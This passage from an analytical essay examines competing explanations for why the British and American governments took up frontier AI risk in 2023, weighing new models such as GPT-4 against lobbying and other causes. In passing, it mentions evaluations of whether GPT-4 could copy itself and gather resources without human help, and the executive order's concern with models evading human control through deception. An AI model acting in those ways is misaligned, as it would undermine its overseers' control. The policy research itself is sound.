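# Why the British and American governments turned to frontier AI risk in 2023: the competing explanations

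## What changed in London and Washington in 2023

Between March and November 2023, the governments of the United Kingdom and the United States began to treat the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible source of catastrophe, a shift referred to here as the 2023 turn. Until then, both had treated AI mainly as a matter of economic growth, biased decisions and lost privacy. By early November, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, President Joe Biden had ordered the developers of very large models to report their safety tests to the American government, and both countries had announced state institutes to test AI systems.

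People still disagree about why the two governments turned to frontier AI risk in 2023. The usual explanation is that OpenAI startled officials with ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022, and GPT-4, the stronger model that followed in March 2023. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) give a version of this explanation in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, writing that ChatGPT galvanised worries that Britain's light-touch approach might not be enough. They write from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and Anderljung was himself involved in the policy debate, having led a 2023 paper on how to regulate the most advanced models. Others credit company lobbying, advisers, scientists, fear of China or political ambition. Judging between these explanations requires a fairly exact idea of what changed, and in some respects less changed than the speeches of that autumn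 suggest.

Officials settled on the name *frontier AI* for the models that worried them. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's guide to the Bletchley meeting, defines these as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model at the frontier in 2023 therefore drops out of the category as better ones arrive.

An *existential risk* is the risk that something kills all of humanity or permanently ruins its future. An engineered epidemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential. Politicians often failed to distinguish the two. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech at the American embassy in London, Kamala Harris (2023) spoke of cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives, and said such dangers were commonly called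 "existential threats". The two governments had turned their attention to catastrophic harm in general, and extinction was the extreme case that drew the headlines.

### The starting point

On 29 March 2023 Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, presented Parliament with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper setting out the UK government's intended policy. The paper proposed five broad principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, which existing regulators would apply in their own fields. Ministers planned no new legislation at first and no AI regulator. As in earlier British papers, they aimed to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because a chatbot that summarises a long article poses different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice.

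Ministers illustrated the harms of AI with examples close to daily life: a deepfake pornographic video, a credit-scoring tool that offers worse loans to people of one race or sex, household devices that record conversations, and hackers with little skill who use a language model to write phishing emails. They mentioned existential risk only briefly, in a box about a planned central unit for monitoring risks. The unit would also watch for "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at most mental work). In *Response AI Regulation White Paper*, a researcher speaking for a programme of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge called even this brief mention encouraging.

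The UK government said that "at this point it would be premature to take specific regulatory action" on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, because acting early would risk stifling innovation and slowing adoption. But in the same passage, ministers promised to make these models a core focus of their monitoring. They suggested that government could track the computing power used to train a model, perhaps with "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". Seven months later, Biden imposed a duty of this kind, adopting one of the main instruments of the turn to frontier AI risk, which the UK government had suggested before the turn began.

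Washington's starting point was similar. Harris recalled that in the years before generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) drew worldwide attention, she and Biden had gathered computer scientists, civil rights activists and business leaders to address deepfakes, privacy violations and algorithmic discrimination. That work led to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles.

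### The steps from April to November

- **24 April.** Sunak and Donelan announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a model that developers train on a very large body of data and can then adapt to many tasks. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, a press release, they put growth, better public services and "sovereign" national capability first. Safety and reliability came in support, largely as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public.
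- **7 June.** Sunak, in Washington to meet Biden, announced that Britain would hold a summit on AI safety that autumn. The subject, according to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, was still loose: the risks of AI, "including frontier systems".
- **21 July.** Seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made a set of promises to the White House. The law firm Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) counts eight of them, none binding.
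- **7 September.** The British government renamed its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, having already turned it towards safety research in June.
- **30 October.** Biden signed Executive Order 14110.
- **1 and 2 November.** Governments met at Bletchley Park and agreed the Bletchley Declaration. Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on the first day, and Sunak converted the taskforce into a British AI Safety Institute.

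The July promises were mainly about testing. The companies agreed to *red-teaming*, in which their own staff and outsiders deliberately attack a system to find its faults. A second law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), lists the areas for testing as misuse, risks to society, and national security concerns such as biology and cyberattack. The companies also promised to share information about risks and to invest in their own cybersecurity. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), from the privacy group EPIC, notes that the federal standards agency had released a voluntary framework for managing AI risk only six months before.

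In London, the change showed in ministers' vocabulary. In March and April they wrote about foundation models, a term for how developers build a model and how widely others can use it. By September they were writing about frontier models, a term for how powerful a model is. In the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), the minister responsible explained that the taskforce's new name acknowledged its role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security. The taskforce had begun, with the same money, as a way to help Britain build and adopt AI. In *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, a response to the white paper, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that works on extreme risks, remarked that "a lot has happened in the world of AI since March".

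### Executive Order 14110

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It doesn't need a vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it. The Federal Register (2025) lists the 2023 order as revoked. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), the full text of the order, is 36 pages long, and only part of it concerns catastrophe.

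That part rests on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Biden used it to make the secretary of commerce collect reports from any company building, or planning to build, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered any broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that performs, or could easily be made to perform, very well at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws against many targets, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

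A company under this duty had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, how it protected that work against sophisticated attackers, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the model had done in red-team tests. Until the commerce department set a better threshold, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to reach the general threshold for a model.

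According to Ritchie and colleagues, the threshold lay above every AI system of the time, so on the day Biden signed, the duty applied only to models not yet built. The reporting section required only disclosure. It set no standard that a model must meet and gave no power to stop a release.

The rest of the order covers many other concerns. Only one of Biden's eight guiding principles is about safety and security. The others concern innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Biden told the State Department to speed up visas for AI specialists. The attorney general was to report on AI in sentencing, bail and predictive policing. The housing department was to issue guidance on software that screens tenants, and the labor department was to remind employers who monitor staff with AI that they must still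 pay for every hour worked. Any explanation of the order based on fear of runaway AI also has to account for these provisions.

### Bletchley, and how the two governments differed

Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the most capable models, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The dangers are hard to predict, they wrote, partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do. They also named bias, privacy, fairness and deceptive content as problems to address. The declaration is not binding, but in it the governments "resolve" to cooperate, "encourage" developers to be open about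 how they test for dangerous capabilities, and look forward to meeting again in 2024.

The two institutes had similar jobs. The British institute's mandate, quoted by Ritchie and colleagues, was to carry out technical evaluations of AI systems "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". Harris said the American institute would create rigorous standards for testing whether models were safe for public use.

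The two governments used similar language but differed in emphasis. In its guide to the summit, the UK government limited the agenda to two kinds of frontier AI risk. The first was misuse, for instance by someone planning a biological attack or a cyberattack, and the second was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with their values and intentions. Officials wrote that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation of jobs also mattered, but were better addressed in existing international forums and through each country's own policies.

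Harris did not accept that division. Speaking in London on the summit's first day, she described a pensioner who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She concluded that AI safety had to mean "the full spectrum of AI risk". The White House had planned this point. In a briefing reproduced by the American Presidency Project (2023), an archive of presidential documents, an official lists the definition of AI safety among the speech's three goals.

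Britain's focus was narrower. Sunak's government built a summit, a taskforce and then an institute around a short list of extreme dangers, while Biden's added those dangers to an already long list of concerns about AI. Yet only Biden's government placed a legal duty on frontier developers. An explanation of the British response may therefore fit the American one badly, which is easy to miss when the two governments are discussed together, as they usually are.

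### Four questions in one

"Why did they turn?" runs together four questions, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from people answering different ones.

Attention to AI may have risen because of a *capability shock*, a sudden public display of what AI can do that changes what officials believe about it. Ritchie and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at 100 million monthly active users by early 2023. A minister who had never read a paper on language models could try one directly.

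Warnings about advanced AI were nearly a decade old by the spring of 2023, so they cannot alone explain why the two governments turned to the issue then, rather than in 2019 or 2026. Political scientists use John Kingdon's term *policy window* for a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that policy can change. The March white paper is a small example, since the proposal to make developers report large training runs was ready before any leader wanted to use it.

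Another question is why governments chose extreme risks as the *frame*, the aspect of a problem that policy is about. Someone who used ChatGPT in early 2023 might well have come away worried about school essays, copyright or office jobs, but probably not about extinction. The British government organised a summit around bioweapons and loss of control, so somebody must have connected those dangers to the product that everyone was talking about.

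Despite their alarm, both governments responded with testing and voluntary promises rather than binding law, perhaps for different reasons. Sunak's party had a majority in Parliament, but he chose to wait. Ritchie and colleagues quote him as saying, shortly before the summit, that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because it was hard to write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. Biden had no such majority in Congress. Harris called the companies' promises "an initial step", said that without strong oversight some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing, and asked for legislation. The main exception was the American reporting duty, which Biden imposed by stretching an old statute.

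The capability shock and corporate lobbying can both explain the governments' actions, though they are often presented as rival explanations, because they can answer different questions. Suppose GPT-4 frightened ministers into acting, and company executives then persuaded them that testing agreements would work better than licences. The shock would explain when ministers acted, and the lobbying would explain what they chose to do.

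### Six explanations and two tests

Sunak's own announcement of the summit contains material for most of the theories. In that one press release the UK government cited the extraordinary speed of AI development, a warning from dozens of experts the week before, a meeting in May between Sunak and the heads of three AI companies, and the freedom to act quickly that Britain had gained by leaving the European Union. A list of reasons in a press release is not evidence of which one moved the prime minister. There are six main explanations:

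- New AI models, above all ChatGPT and GPT-4, showed officials abilities they had not expected and forced them to respond.
- The leading AI companies, in 2023 chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, used their access to leaders to steer policy towards distant dangers and mild rules; in its harshest form this is a charge of *regulatory capture*, a state of affairs in which rules or agencies come to serve the industry they are meant to govern.
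- The *AI safety community*, the researchers, think tanks and funders concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, supplied governments with advisers and ready proposals, helped by money from *effective altruism*, a movement that directs money and careers to where it calculates they do most good.
- Eminent scientists warned in public that AI could threaten humanity, and leaders believed them.
- Rivalry with China had already made advanced AI a question of national security, so that officials were ready to see its dangers in those terms.
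- Political leaders saw something to gain, such as a world role for Britain after Brexit or, in Washington, a record of action while Congress stood still.

Two tests, named by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, help scholars sort such claims when they study causes within a single case. In a *hoop test*, they look for a fact that must hold if an explanation is true; if it does not hold, the explanation is in doubt. In a *smoking-gun test*, they look for a fact that would be very surprising unless the explanation were true.

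Suppose someone has taken a birthday cake from an office fridge, and Tom is a suspect. Checking whether he was in the building that afternoon is a hoop test. If he was in another city, he couldn't have taken the cake. If he was in the building, that is only weak evidence against him, because thirty other people were there too. Finding the empty cake box in his bag would be a smoking gun, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for it to be there. Not finding it there wouldn't clear him, since he could have put it in a bin.

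The same asymmetry applies to 2023. If scientists' warnings changed Sunak's mind, he must have known of them before he acted, so evidence that he had not would disprove the claim. Evidence that he had read them would not rule out the other explanations, because in the same weeks he was also meeting executives, hearing from advisers and reading about ChatGPT. A private note in which he gave the warnings as his reason, against his own political interest, would be much stronger evidence. Governments seldom publish such notes, so most of the available tests are hoop tests, which can rule out an explanation but not confirm it, and several explanations will probably pass the same ones.

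## The case that new AI models forced the change

People had been warning about advanced AI for years before 2023, and the most obvious change in the winter before the two governments took up the issue was in the technology. The researcher Haydn Belfield has remarked that circumstances changed and the lobbying did not. On this account, two products that OpenAI released within four months of each other led the governments to act after years of argument had failed. The explanation is simple and assumes nothing about hidden influence or private motives, so anyone who prefers another should show what the two releases leave unexplained.

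### How a chatbot could change policy

Before ChatGPT, most politicians learned about advances in AI second-hand. They could read that a DeepMind system had beaten the world champion at the board game Go, but few had any use for such a system themselves. ChatGPT drafted letters, answered questions and wrote computer code for anybody who typed a request. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion about the chatbot, treats its launch as a "focusing event" because people could form opinions about advanced AI from their own use of it.

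ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December 2022, its first full month, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), a note by the Washington technology think tank ITIF. It probably reached 100 million users in two months, compared with about nine months for TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram. These are outside estimates by the bank UBS, based on data from an analytics firm, according to Hu's Reuters report, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023).

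Some of the best evidence that people in office changed their minds comes from American local government. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 500 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022, and about 500 again in May and June 2023 (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. In 2022 slightly more officials expected AI's effects up to 2100 to be good than bad, but a year later 55% expected them to be bad and 22% good. Hatz and colleagues caution that they cannot rule out other influences. By the second survey, officials could also have read scientists' public warnings about AI.

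ChatGPT first ran on a model called GPT-3.5. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), a paper from the month after the launch, reported that GPT-3.5 correctly answered 50.3% of multiple-choice practice questions from the exam that American lawyers must pass, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers expected a language model to pass that part of the exam in the near future, and OpenAI released one that could, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives both models' scores on many tests, most of them designed for people. American school pupils take the AP exams in this selection for university credit.

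| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| LSAT, for admission to law school | 149 | 163 |
| US biology olympiad semifinal (out of 150) | 43 | 87 |
| AP Calculus BC (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| GRE writing, for graduate school (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |

GPT-4 scored much higher than GPT-3.5 in law, biology and mathematics, but no higher in essay writing. In competitive programming, both models ranked below 95% of human entrants. Newspapers most often repeated the bar exam result, in which OpenAI placed GPT-4 around the top 10% of candidates and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. That comparison overstated GPT-4's standing. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, a later paper, traces the top-10% figure to a February sitting, when most candidates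 had failed the previous July. GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates and slightly below the median of those who passed. GPT-3.5 scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so the corrected figures still show a gap of some sixty percentile points between two models released less than four months apart.

Specialists revised their forecasts too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060, and it had moved by only one year in the six years before that. These dates are rough, since researchers who were asked about automating every occupation, instead of every task,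 gave even odds only by 2116. The survey ran in autumn 2023, too late to have influenced the decision to hold a summit, but its results suggest what experts were probably telling officials that year.

Meanwhile, existing policy quickly became outdated. Ritchie and colleagues recount that in July 2022 the British government told regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". The law firm Shoosmiths' *The UK approach to generative AI* points out that the white paper of March 2023, unlike the 2022 policy, dealt directly with generative AI and foundation models. Ministers had planned to leave each use of AI to the regulator for that field, but that plan is poorly suited to a single model that gives legal, medical and financial advice. Some members of the House of Lords argued that spring that the plan was already out of date. At the time of the summit,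 a Downing Street spokesman said it was about technology that was developing extremely quickly.

### What the explanation predicts

If new models caused the change, governments in many countries should have turned to frontier AI risk soon after the releases, since a chatbot that is available in London is available in Stockholm on the same day. It also shouldn't have mattered much who was in office or who was advising them. A Labour prime minister or a Republican president with different advisers would have responded in roughly the same way as Sunak and Biden.

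This explanation predicts attention fairly well. It fits the shift among Republican local officials, and Hatz and colleagues note that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. In *Governance fix*, Ulnicane traces a run of international initiatives on generative AI, by the G7, the OECD and the organisers of the British summit, to the controversies that followed ChatGPT's launch. One exception is Sweden, where Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied opinion pieces in leading newspapers for *Setting the AI Agenda* and found, provisionally, that academics were leading the debate while politicians stayed relatively quiet.

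The arrival of new models explains the content of policy less well. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), which compared the European Union, China and the United States, found that policy responses came rapidly but varied widely in scope and subject. China's rules on generative AI, for example, focus on controlling what the systems produce. American state legislators, who had access to the same chatbot as Biden, introduced 191 AI bills in 2023 and enacted 14. The new laws covered subjects such as police use of AI, profiling and deepfakes in political advertisements. Politicians seem to have concluded from the shock that AI mattered, but to have decided for themselves what was wrong with it.

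### What the models did and what governments feared

People who used ChatGPT in early 2023 could see its faults, including invented facts stated with confidence. Teachers worried that students would use it to write essays, and by March InsideHook's *GPT-4 Is Acing Almost Every Higher-Learning Exam* (2023) assumed its readers shared that worry. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the new model, admitted that GPT-4 still reinforced social biases. Some versions had given hedged answers when testers asked whether women should be allowed to vote.

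The dangers that later dominated the British summit were much harder to find in the product. OpenAI had engaged more than 50 outside experts to look for risks of many kinds, including catastrophic ones, and published what they found:

- **Weapons.** GPT-4 shortened research, in some cases by several hours, but access to it was not enough to build a weapon. Its answers were often too vague to use, or contained errors that would have set an attacker back, and testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances.
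- **Hacking.** It could explain some software flaws and draft phishing emails. It performed poorly at building working attacks on the flaws it was shown.
- **Loss of control.** The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

Outside specialists interpreted the weapons results similarly. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security institute, observed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) that GPT-4 did not seem to supply the scientific steps between acquiring materials and developing and distributing a pathogen.

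The main weakness of the capability shock explanation is that GPT-4 had performed poorly when tested for the dangers that later concerned the government. Testers found that it fell short on weapons, hacking and one form of escaping human control, yet Biden's order named the same three dangers seven months after the model's release. Someone must also have had those dangers in mind beforehand to test for them, and OpenAI conceded that its way of choosing experts probably favoured the risks that already concerned academics and AI firms.

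### The reply from the rate of improvement

Defenders of the explanation answer that officials were reacting to how fast the models were improving, not to what GPT-4 could do in March 2023. On this view, rapid progress can be alarming even before the models are dangerous. *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the UK government published a week before the summit, said that recent progress had surprised forecasters and machine learning experts alike. It gave the example of calculus, in which GPT-3.5 scored below most human candidates and GPT-4 scored around the middle, although the two models were released "just months apart".

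There were also technical reasons to expect models to keep improving. Developers had found that a language model's error in predicting the next piece of text falls in a regular way as they use more computing power to train it, though never below a certain floor. OpenAI measured this relationship in small models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and used it to predict GPT-4's final error accurately. If this relationship holds, a company can get a better model by paying for more computing power.

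The formula doesn't show what the better model will be able to do, and the UK government wrote in its discussion paper that nobody could reliably predict which specific abilities would appear with more computing. A minister who accepted that models would improve in unpredictable ways had reasonable grounds to prepare for dangers that no existing model posed. Sunak spoke in these terms in his speech of 26 October, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. He named biological weapons and, as the most unlikely but extreme case, loss of control, and then said that people did not need to lose sleep over the latter "right now". Biden's reporting threshold, which was above every model of the time, also seems to have been set with the next model in mind.

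The reply is a good one, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Part of the apparent speed came from OpenAI's release schedule, since the company had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT. The discussion paper appeared months after Sunak had announced the summit and carries a notice that it is not government policy, so it may record reasons that officials assembled later. Fast improvement also doesn't explain why officials focused on frontier risk, since someone who expected the same rate of improvement to continue could have worried about mass unemployment or fraud instead.

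The researchers' survey supports the same conclusion. New models moved researchers' expected date for human-level AI thirteen years closer, but the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, stayed at 5%. If officials reacted similarly, the new models made an existing fear urgent but did not create it. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes the British shift to both a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, describes how organisations concerned with frontier risks saw ChatGPT open a policy window and worked hard to use it.

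Other scholars doubt that leaders were deeply shocked. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, in *Frontier AI, power and the public interest*, contrast the rhetoric of historic transformation with its results, mostly voluntary promises and light-touch institutes. Leaders who believed the rhetoric might have done more, though frightened leaders may also do little because they don't know what to do.

### The white paper as a test

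The British white paper came out four months after ChatGPT and fifteen days after GPT-4, but it did not shift policy toward frontier risk. Defenders of the view that new models forced the change can fairly reply that the paper was planned before GPT-4 came out, and that officials could hardly have rewritten a national policy in two weeks. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2023* (2023), a guide for lawyers, the paper had been due by the end of 2022 and was delayed while the country changed prime ministers.

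However, the law firm Walker Morris (2023) reports in its summary of the white paper that the government was mindful of how rapidly language models were advancing and of the unforeseen risks they might create. Ministers therefore already knew about the rapid progress that is supposed to have changed their minds, and had decided to wait. Nearly six weeks after GPT-4's release, they were still presenting their new taskforce mainly as a way to promote economic growth. Governments can take time to respond to new AI capabilities, and a delay of two or three months is not long by Whitehall's standards. But OpenAI released no successor to GPT-4 between late April and early June, when Sunak announced a summit on AI safety, so the models' effect in those weeks must have come through what people were telling ministers about them.

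## The case that AI companies steered it

In the spring of 2023, few people outside the leading AI companies had studied the newest models closely, so ministers who wanted to understand them had good reason to ask the companies. Some critics have argued that the companies used that position to influence what governments worried about. These critics include Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London; Deborah Raji, who studies how outsiders can audit algorithms; and two research and campaign groups, the AI Now Institute in New York and AlgorithmWatch in Berlin.

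Proponents of this explanation argue that AI companies gain when people talk about future danger. If the gravest risks come from systems that don't exist yet, the companies building those systems know the most about them, and a frightened government needs their advice. Strict rules can wait, in their view, because nobody can write detailed rules for systems that haven't been built. Meanwhile, officials pay less attention to products already on sale that discriminate or misuse personal data. If a government wants to act at once, a technology that sounds so dangerous seems to call for licences, which a rich company can afford more easily than a small rival.

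In 2025, the AI Now Institute wrote that existential concerns had "often eclipsed the long list of material harms" from corporate control of AI, and had tied governments more closely to the industry. Marsh (2023) made a similar case in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for AlgorithmWatch just after the Bletchley summit. At its most cynical, he wrote, the talk of catastrophe could be an attempt to protect market power and capture regulation. But he thought well-meaning technologists could also skew a government's priorities, because they would naturally find the newest technology more interesting than duller harms that were already happening, and a government that listened mainly to them would come to share their interests.

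### Strict rules or weak ones

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Influence alone is not enough, because companies can also give officials good advice.

In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, companies capture a regulator to get strict rules. A taxi firm might persuade a city to limit the number of taxis and so keep competitors out. Later scholars added the opposite case, in which the firm persuades the city not to inspect its brakes. Critics have accused the AI companies of both, but the first kind of capture would have led governments to introduce licences in 2023, and the second to settle for promises from the companies.

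Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. Most of the experts were American, and none then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most did not think that American policy had been captured, and they worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules designed to shut out competitors. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials discuss, as an important way for companies to affect policy. One British expert described companies holding workshops for policymakers to shape which harms they saw as important. The sample is small and not random, but it suggests that the critics' concern about framing was common among people who followed AI policy.

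Companies can influence a government by paying lobbyists, meeting leaders whom others cannot reach, and controlling information and models that officials need. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

### Paid lobbying

Lobbying on AI in Washington roughly doubled in 2023, after four flat years. Cheng and Tanglis (2024) measured this using official disclosures in *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen. They counted each lobbyist once per client, so their total of 3,410 lobbyists for 2023 represents 2,136 people.

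| Year | Organisations lobbying on AI | Lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 270 | 1,394 |
| 2020 | 297 | 1,619 |
| 2021 | 262 | 1,535 |
| 2022 | 272 | 1,552 |
| 2023 | 566 | 3,410 |

Cheng and Tanglis's count for Public Citizen included lobbying on related subjects such as self-driving cars and facial recognition. Corporations and their trade groups hired 85% of the lobbyists counted. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, searched more narrowly and found a steeper rise, from 158 organisations lobbying on AI in 2022 to 451 in 2023 (Henshall, 2024, *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*).

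These figures are weaker evidence for the critics than they appear. Technology companies employed only a fifth of the lobbyists. Intuit, which sells tax software, had 64, more than Microsoft's 60, and hundreds more worked for banks, carmakers, hospitals and broadcasters, few of whom had any reason to talk about extinction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a smaller developer, together spent just $610,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty*. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on lobbying across all subjects, but Henshall notes that nobody knows how much of that went on AI.

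The timing of the lobbying also weakens this case. The number of AI lobbyists approaching the White House rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the last, after the companies had made their July promises and as late as Biden's order. Cheng and Tanglis themselves describe the surge as a response to the technology and to the order. Some of the growth did come earlier, since OpenSecrets' *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall* reports that over 350 organisations lobbied on AI in the first nine months of the year, more than double the total for all of 2022. But a lobbyist quoted by Bloomberg Government traced the rush to "the ChatGPT moment", which suggests that many companies hired lobbyists because politicians were already interested.

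AI lobbying spending has since grown much further, to a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). That same year, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) describes the industry as pressing for light regulation. If lobbying money had been the main cause of Washington's interest in catastrophic risk, that interest should have grown as spending did.

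The best documents on what lobbyists asked for come from Brussels, and Perrigo (2023) obtained them through freedom of information requests for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The European Union was drafting its AI Act, which puts strict duties of transparency and human oversight on "high risk" systems. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told officials they feared that general-purpose models would fall into that class. In September, the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though people could put it to risky uses. OpenAI also asked lawmakers to drop an amendment covering systems whose output could pass for human work, and to exempt some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions.

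The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave developers of foundation models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing, so OpenAI may not have been solely responsible for the outcome.

Perrigo published the documents just after Altman had spent a month touring world capitals and calling for global regulation. The documents are good evidence that OpenAI wanted milder binding rules than its public statements implied. But OpenAI told Brussels that its models were fairly safe and that it was already managing the risks well, so the documents don't show it using fear of catastrophe to get milder rules.

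### Meetings with leaders

On 4 May 2023 Harris met four chief executives at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. According to the White House (2023), nine other senior officials took part, including the national security adviser, the commerce secretary and the president's chief of staff, and Biden dropped by. The published list of participants includes no academics, trade unionists or civil rights campaigners, although the White House said it was talking to such groups separately.

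The meeting covered how open companies should be about their systems, how to test them for safety, and how to protect them from attackers. Eleven weeks later all four companies signed the July promises, which dealt with the same subjects. OpenAI had already paid outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release, so promising such testing required little change. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that a large company may agree to rules of this kind because it would like its existing practice to become the standard, which its competitors would then have to meet too. The critics therefore have a fairly good case that the companies steered the choice of remedy.

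The 4 May meeting is weaker evidence that the companies influenced which dangers governments focused on. The White House said officials had called the meeting to share their own concerns with the executives. It listed risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but did not mention extinction. Officials also pressed the companies to follow the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which is mostly about present harms. This account may be flattering, since governments naturally present themselves as the ones putting pressure on companies. But it fits what happened in London later that month, when Sunak met the heads of the three leading companies and, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), surprised them by raising the risks himself.

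British critics also complained about the order in which the government consulted people. In its summary of the talks before Bletchley, the UK government said it had "engaged extensively with frontier AI companies". It also listed 24 events with businesses, charities, researchers and others. Participants in these events broadly accepted the frontier risks but also raised bias, disinformation and jobs. By its own account, the government invited these wider views after publishing the summit's objectives. Most people outside government and the leading companies could therefore comment on the agenda but not set it. This doesn't show that the companies set it, since ministers had other advisers too.

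Industry's access to officials was at least as good in Brussels. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which 77% of senior European Commission figures' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Yet the European Union kept to its plan for a binding law organised mainly around the uses of AI, and did not refocus its policy on catastrophe. Frequent meetings with companies evidently don't produce a focus on frontier risk by themselves. Critics also cite Sunak's later job at Anthropic, but he took it after leaving office, so it is weak evidence of what moved him in 2023.

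### Information, and the fight over model weights

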